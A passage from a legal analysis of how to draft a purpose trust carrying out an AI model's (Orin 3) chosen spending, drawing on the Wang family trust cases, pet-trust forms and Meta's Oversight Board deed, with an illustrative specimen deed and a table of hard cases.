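The trustee can apply to the court to change the purpose, and so can the settlor, unless the deed excludes it. The Orin 3 developer should exclude itself, because otherwise it could ask the court to replace malaria nets with a purpose that better serves the company. An enforcer can apply only if the deed appoints her under the subsection on variation, which is separate from the one on enforcement. A deed that mentions only enforcement may leave her unable to propose a new purpose. The Attorney General can enforce a trust when nobody else will, but cannot apply to vary it. The court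 can order that the costs come out of the trust, and a contested application that cost $150,000 would use up 15% of the fund.

The Cayman statute is narrower and gives more protection. The trustee of a special trust must apply to the court if the trust's terms become impossible, impracticable or unlawful to carry out, or if changed circumstances mean that they no longer achieve its general intent. The court then reforms the trust, keeping as close as it can to that intent. If it can't find a suitable reform, the trustee disposes of the money as though the trust had failed. The trustee needn't apply if the deed has its own way of reforming the trust.

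Much would therefore depend on how the judge read the general intent. If it was to reward Orin 3 for its help, she might pick a cause the model had mentioned in an old transcript. If it was to do whatever Orin 3 asked from time to time, and every copy has gone, there may be no purpose close enough to the original. A recital explaining why the developer made the trust would help her, as would a transcript the custodian has kept.

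### Swapping in another model

A trustee might prefer to amend the deed herself rather than go to court. In December 2022, the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, dealt with a similar move in another dispute over the Wang family's money.

The Wang brothers set up a family trust for their children and later descendants on the same day in 2001 as their first purpose trust. The family trust held a company worth about US$560 million by the time of the Bermuda appeal. The trust deed let the trustee add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as beneficiaries. In September 2005 the trustee's five directors, four of whom were the brothers' children, added the trustee of the purpose trust, excluded the whole family, and transferred everything to the purpose trust. They believed the brothers wanted this, but they didn't ask a court to approve it.

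The Privy Council held that the wording of the power was wide enough to allow the change, but declared the change void because a trustee may use a power only for the purpose for which the settlor gave it. The brothers had divided their wealth into one part for society and a smaller part for their family, and the power to add and exclude people existed to further the family's interests. This limit applied even though another clause called the trustee's discretion "absolute and unfettered".

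A court works out the purpose of such a power objectively, as at the date of the deed. It can look at the deed, the circumstances at the time, and documents the settlor meant to be read with the deed, such as a letter of wishes. The settlor's later wishes may guide the trustee in using the power properly, but they can't change its purpose.

The Privy Council refused to adopt the stricter rule that Winston Wong's lawyers had asked for, under which no amendment could ever destroy the basic character of a trust. An Australian court had accepted in *Kearns v Hill* (1990) that modern family trusts often allow fundamental changes, so whether a change is allowed depends on the particular deed. But the Privy Council did recognise a "strong presumption" that a power of amendment is not there to alter the trust's purpose. This remark wasn't essential to the decision, since the power to add and exclude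 people was not a power of amendment. It is still the best available guide to what a Bermuda court would do, and English judges would take it seriously.

Suppose the Orin 3 deed lets the trustee "amend any provision", and she replaces "Orin 3" with "Orin 4" because the developer, who is the settlor, asks her to. The wording covers the change, but a judge would probably conclude that the power was there to help carry out Orin 3's wishes, for instance by changing the custodian or adding a new file format. The swap would then be void, and the trustee might have to repay whatever she had spent at Orin 4's request, even though the developer sincerely wanted the change.

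She would have a better case if no copy of Orin 3 remained and the model had agreed, in a statement attached to the deed at signing, that Orin 4 could speak for it. The swap would then serve the original purpose by other means. Even so, she should ask the court first.

A power that the developer keeps for itself works differently, because the developer may not have to use it in the trust's interests. The court then mainly considers what the words allow. In *Re Dyer* (1935), an Australian settlor had raised money from the public for an orchestra in Victoria and had reserved a power to "vary" the trusts. When the orchestra proved difficult to establish, the court had to decide whether the income could go to various musical associations instead. The trial judge held that the power did not allow the original purpose to be abandoned. The appeal judges agreed with his reasoning but decided the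 case on another ground. Two of them thought that "vary" was not an apt word for substituting one trust for another.

A developer could avoid *Dyer* by reserving a power to "replace Orin 3 with any other model". A court might well uphold the power, since the words are clear and nobody else gave money. But the developer could then replace Orin 3 the day after it finished helping the developer.

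## What would a workable clause say, and how does it handle hard cases?

A workable clause identifies one set of files, specifies how and when someone will question the model, and directs the money to a useful alternative if the model gives no answer. The illustrative clause below rewrites the one-line Orin 3 deed in this way. It is not legal advice, and no court has tested it.

Nobody seems to have published a purpose trust deed for an AI model, so the nearest comparisons are other trusts. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025) is for a non-charitable purpose trust under Delaware law. Meta, then called Facebook, created the trust in 2019 to support a panel that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. For animals, the Ohio State Bar Association's *Pet Planning* (2023) offers sample clauses and advice for lawyers.

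The specimen assumes Bermuda law. Carey Olsen's *The use of Bermuda purpose trusts in enforcements and corporate/debt restructurings* (2026) notes that an enforcer is optional there and that the settlor may serve as enforcer. The Orin 3 developer should appoint someone else, because the enforcer may have to act against the developer.

The deed would have four schedules: the files and their hashes, the test for copies, the twelve projects, and the procedure for questioning the model.

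### The specimen

> **Clause 1.** "Orin 3" means the files that the Developer released on [launch day] and whose SHA-256 and BLAKE3 hashes appear in Schedule 1. The Custodian has checked a sealed copy against Schedule 1 and signed the schedule. Product names and changes to what the Developer sells do not affect this definition.

This removes the doubt about whether "Orin 3" means the weights, the product or one conversation. It leaves out the system prompt and any memories the model had when it agreed to help. A mistyped hash could leave the deed describing a file that doesn't exist, so the custodian checks the schedule before anyone signs.

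> **Clause 2.** A copy counts as Orin 3 if somebody made it from the Schedule 1 files by a method listed in Schedule 2, and if it predicts the same next token as the sealed copy in at least 90% of the places recorded there.

The trustee no longer has to judge whether a quantised copy is close enough. Schedule 2 records the sealed copy's predictions in advance, so the custodian can run the test even after losing the sealed copy. The schedule lists conversion methods because some programs use sample text to adjust the weights as they round them, which is hard to distinguish from light training. The drawback is that the list won't include better methods invented later.

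> **Clause 3.** If the Custodian cannot run Orin 3, the highest-ranking successor that the Custodian can run answers in its place. A successor is a model that the Developer made by further training Orin 3 or another successor, and whose hashes the Custodian registered within 30 days after that training ended. A merged model is a successor only if every model merged into it is Orin 3 or a successor. Successors rank by total further training since Orin 3, least first, and then by date of registration.

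The trustee always has a single model to consult, and neither Orin 4 nor a stranger's model can qualify. But the developer can keep an inconvenient descendant off the register, or register one it has trained to give the answers the developer wants. Clause 4 limits what the developer could gain from this by allowing only answers from a fixed list.

Pet trusts deal with descendants much more briefly. The sample form in *Estate Planning for Pet Owners* has the owner choose whether the trustee "shall", "may" or "shall not" pay for an animal's offspring. According to the Ohio State Bar Association, Ohio's statute doesn't allow the owner that choice, except perhaps for offspring already in gestation. These forms don't need to define "offspring", because people rarely disagree about whether one animal is the offspring of another.

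> **Clause 4.** The Trustee shall spend the fund on the Projects in Schedule 3 that Orin 3 chooses. Orin 3 chooses a Project if it names that Project in at least 80% of runs under every wording in Schedule 4. The Custodian shall carry out Schedule 4 once, 90 days after the date of this deed. The Trustee shall fund the chosen Projects in order of their total counts, each up to its limit in Schedule 3. If money remains when every chosen Project has reached its limit or can take no more, the Custodian shall carry out Schedule 4 again without those Projects. Each result is final unless the Custodian departed from Schedule 4. Nothing in this deed depends on whether Orin 3 has wishes in any other sense.

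This settles which answers count, and a judge doesn't have to decide whether a model can want anything. Suppose Orin 3 chooses only malaria nets, which have a limit of $400,000, and the trustee reaches that limit in the fourth year. The custodian then asks about the other eleven projects, and the trustee spends the remaining $600,000 according to the answer. However, Orin 3 can't choose anything outside the list, and the 80% rule will sometimes reject a choice that appears in most of its answers.

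The clause should also specify what the trustee may buy for each project. *Estate Planning for Pet Owners* describes *In re Rogers* (1966), in which an Arizona court thought it unreasonable for a dog's carer to buy a car to transport the dog. The court considered it a matter of opinion whether a washing machine for the dog's bedding was reasonable. A project described as "storing the weights" could lead to the same argument about a new server room.

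> **Clause 5.** If Orin 3 chooses no Project, or if clause 7 requires it, the Trustee shall divide the remaining money equally among the first four Projects in Schedule 3 that can still take it, whatever their limits. This purpose is independent of every other purpose in this deed. If a court holds any of them void, the Trustee holds the fund for this purpose alone.

A court can enforce this purpose without knowing anything about AI. The Association of Jersey Charities' *The AJC Trust* (2018), a draft deed for a grant-making trust, has a similar clause that deletes any invalid purpose and keeps the others. But that trust is charitable, and courts try harder to save charitable trusts.

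Someone challenging the Orin 3 deed would argue that a clause inside a void deed can't rescue it, as Winston Wong's barrister argued about the Wang trusts' amendment clause. The developer could reply that clause 5 declares a separate purpose from the first day, so it isn't repairing the deed. That reply should have a reasonable chance of succeeding in Bermuda, but an English court might still apply its all-or-nothing rule. Even if the fallback saves the trust, the promise may not be kept, because the money may go to projects that Orin 3 never chose.

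> **Clause 6.** If the Trustee doubts whether a file or model meets clause 1, 2 or 3, the Trustee shall ask [a named laboratory] or, if it cannot act, [a second laboratory]. The Expert shall apply those clauses as written and answer in writing, with reasons, within 60 days. The answer binds everyone unless the Expert acted in bad faith or reached a result that no reasonable expert could reach. If the Expert does not answer in time, the file or model does not count for the consultation then due.

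The expert decides questions of fact and doesn't define the clause's terms, so the clause should avoid most of the unsettled law on determination clauses. The trust has to pay her fee, and her decision will usually stand even if it is wrong.

The Oversight Board deed uses a similar method to decide whether a trustee has become incapable. Two doctors, at least one of them a certified specialist in the relevant field, must examine him, and everyone may then rely on their certificate. If his capacity is in question and he won't release his medical records, the deed treats him as incapable. That rule pushes a trustee who wants to keep his post to release his records, but it wouldn't work on the Orin 3 developer, which might withhold a model's training records because it wants the expert to exclude that model.

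The specimen treats the expert's silence as a no, because a model counted by mistake could direct hundreds of thousands of dollars, while leaving one out by mistake usually just moves the question to the next model in line. In the Association of Jersey Charities draft, by contrast, the trustees need the enforcer's consent for some decisions but may go ahead without it if she doesn't reply within 31 days.

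> **Clause 7.** If a consultation under clause 4 falls due and the Custodian cannot lawfully run Orin 3 or any successor, the Trustee shall invest the fund and ask the Developer and every archive named in Schedule 1 for a matching copy. The Custodian may run any matching copy that it can lawfully obtain, and the Developer licenses that use. If the Custodian still cannot run Orin 3 or a successor after 24 months, clause 5 applies permanently. Retiring, renaming or replacing a product does not suspend or end any purpose.

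The trustee knows when to wait, where to search and when to stop. Even a genuine copy will be too late if it turns up in the twenty-fifth month. For lost animals, *Estate Planning for Pet Owners* suggests that the deed require proof of a search, such as police reports, newspaper advertisements and copies of posters. Here, the trustee's letters to the archives would serve as that proof.

> **Clause 8.** If the purposes of this deed are void from the start, or later fail or end, the Trustee shall pay any remaining money to [a named charity and its registration number]. None of it shall return to the Developer or any company under common control with the Developer. The Developer has given the charity nothing in the past five years and shall give it nothing while this trust lasts.

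The developer no longer gains $1 million by deleting the model or challenging the deed. It also can't recover the money if its lawyers made an honest mistake.

Meta's deed is only a partial model. If the Oversight Board trustees decide that the purpose can no longer be fulfilled, the money goes to organisations that protect free expression, but Meta helps choose them. With that power, the Orin 3 developer could pick a group it had already planned to support. Meta may also swap trust assets for others of equal value. If the developer had that right, it might replace the cash with its own shares.

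A charity named in clause 8 has a reason to want the main purposes to fail. The Ohio State Bar Association thinks whoever receives the leftover money could challenge a pet trust in court, but that a respected charity is less likely to do so than a relative. The developer could further reduce the risk of a challenge by choosing a charity that already receives money from one of the listed projects.

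### Hard cases under both wordings

| Case | "The wishes of Orin 3 and its successors" | The specimen |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the same weights under two product names | Unclear whether the second product counts | Both contain Orin 3, because the hashes match |
| The developer updates the weights without announcing it | The trustee may question the new model without knowing | No effect on the sealed copy; the new model may be a successor |
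| Quantised copy | Probably counts, but the deed gives no test | Counts if it passes both parts of clause 2 |
| A stranger fine-tunes leaked weights | Arguably a successor | Not a successor, because the developer didn't make it |
| Heron 2, the merge with another company's model | Unclear how much of Orin 3 is enough | Not a successor, because Heron isn't one |
| A new model trained on Orin 3's outputs | Unclear, especially if it has the Orin name | Not a successor, because its weights don't descend from Orin 3's |
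| The custodian loses the reference copy | The deed never required one | Another matching copy, then a successor, then a 24-month search, then the fallback |

An unannounced update to the model is like a carer secretly swapping one pet for another. To guard against such swaps, the ABA Journal's *Animal Law* suggests appointing an enforcer who checks on the animal. The specimen needs less checking because the custodian puts questions to a sealed copy.

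An exact leaked copy of the weights is Orin 3, because clause 1 applies regardless of who holds the files, but a stranger's fine-tune is excluded. If the custodian's and the developer's copies were both lost, a leaked copy might still allow the consultation to go ahead. The developer's licence in clause 7 would remove the developer's objection to running that copy, though the custodian would still have to obtain it lawfully.

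Excluding models trained on Orin 3's outputs is the most debatable result in the table. Orin 3 Mini may sound more like Orin 3 than a heavily retrained descendant does, and some settlors would want to include it. They could add "or by training a new model mainly to imitate Orin 3's answers", but the expert would then have to decide what the engineers mainly intended. The specimen omits this wording to avoid that question, at the expense of some continuity of character.

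Clause 3 of the specimen still leaves some doubt because it depends on what "the Developer" made. The developer may change its name, sell its model business or have a subsidiary do the training, so the deed also needs a rule for the company's successors. Meta's deed already has to state that the settlor was formerly Facebook. It also defines an affiliate by control, meaning the power to direct a company's management, and the Orin 3 deed could use a similar definition. Companies have registration numbers and public records of ownership, so tracing them should be much easier than tracing models.

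Schedule 3 also carries a risk because it combines charitable projects, such as malaria nets, with non-charitable ones, such as storing the weights. Kawaley allowed that combination in the Wang case, but the losing side appealed. A cautious developer could put the two kinds of project in separate trusts, which would require a second deed.

### Narrow or broad?

Lawyers who draft pet trusts also have to choose between narrow and broad descriptions. One sample clause from the Ohio State Bar Association covers a single cockatoo, identified by her birth month, leg band and microchip. Another covers every animal that the owner owns or mainly cares for during her lifetime. The cockatoo clause makes it hard to substitute another bird, but it doesn't cover any bird the owner gets later. Two lawyers quoted in *Estate Planning for Pet Owners* think it would be "onerous" to sign a new document whenever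 an animal joins the family. The ASPCA likewise lets owners describe their pets as a class.

An equally broad clause for models might cover "every model that the Developer sells under the Orin name". It would probably be certain enough, since a trustee can find out what a company sells, and it would last as long as the brand. But the developer decides which models get the name. A pet owner has no reason to defeat her own trust by taking in more cats, but the developer of Orin 3 is the other party to the deal and may prefer a model that requests less.

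A clause covering "models that carry on Orin 3's character" would be harder for the developer to manipulate by renaming products, and could apply to technology nobody has thought of yet. It would be the easiest to attack in court, because nobody could say how much of that character a model must keep.

The broad wording of Meta's Oversight Board deed has worked so far. Its purpose covers content decisions on "one or more online platforms, including without limitation Facebook and Instagram", and it now mentions Threads, which Meta launched in 2023. The parties have still amended or restated the deed six times since 2019. The trustees may change it only with Meta's consent, and only as far as they think necessary or advisable to carry out the purpose. The breadth does little harm because the trustees mainly fund one known board and don't have to decide which website is the true successor to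 Facebook.

A narrow description of a model soon stops matching the models on sale. This matters less for the Orin 3 trust, because the developer owes its promise to the model that found the flaws, and that model's files don't change. The technical parts of the deed are more likely to become obsolete, since in thirty years the file format may be unfamiliar and the test software may not run.

The Oversight Board deed has a useful approach to this kind of change. It raises trustees' pay in line with a published price index, and if the index disappears, the corporate trustee must choose a reasonably similar one. Because the deed states that the aim is to adjust pay fairly for inflation, anyone can judge the replacement against that aim. The Orin 3 deed could likewise let the custodian adopt a new file format, hash function or conversion method, with the stated aim of identifying and running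 the same weights. "Reasonably similar" would be dangerous in the definition of a successor but much less harmful in a clause about software.

The developer also has to decide how far the trustee may later change the trust's purposes. The law firm Ogier notes that a Jersey purpose trust deed may include a power to add or remove purposes. The Association of Jersey Charities draft lets its trustees add any lawful purpose with the enforcer's consent. A trustee with that power could add a purpose that suited the developer and spend Orin 3's money on it.

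The Wang deeds are more restrictive. Their amendment clause, as quoted by the Supreme Court of Bermuda, lets the trustees change almost any provision, but not the recital containing the Founders' Vision, and every change must be consistent with the principles in that recital. The Orin 3 deed could similarly prohibit any change to clauses 1, 3, 4 and 8. If every project listed in Schedule 3 closed, the trustee could still add another with the enforcer's written agreement.

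The best compromise is probably to define the model narrowly and the spending more broadly. The clause must settle whether a particular model may answer for Orin 3, yes or no, and a loose definition invites a dispute each time. A project can safely be broader because most payments will still fall clearly inside or outside it, and "reducing deaths from malaria in the countries listed" will outlast "buying nets from one supplier". But a broader project also gives the trustee more room to depart from what Orin 3 chose. If it chose nets, the wording would still let her pay for a vaccine later, so the briefing should tell the model how much freedom each project gives her.

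Even this short specimen needs a trustee, an enforcer, a custodian, an expert and a charity. The Ohio State Bar Association warns lawyers not to sacrifice practicality for complexity, because real people have to carry out the plan. Under Ohio law, a trustee or court may end a non-charitable trust that holds less than $100,000 if the money no longer justifies the running costs. For a promise of a few thousand dollars, paying at once would be better than drafting a deed.
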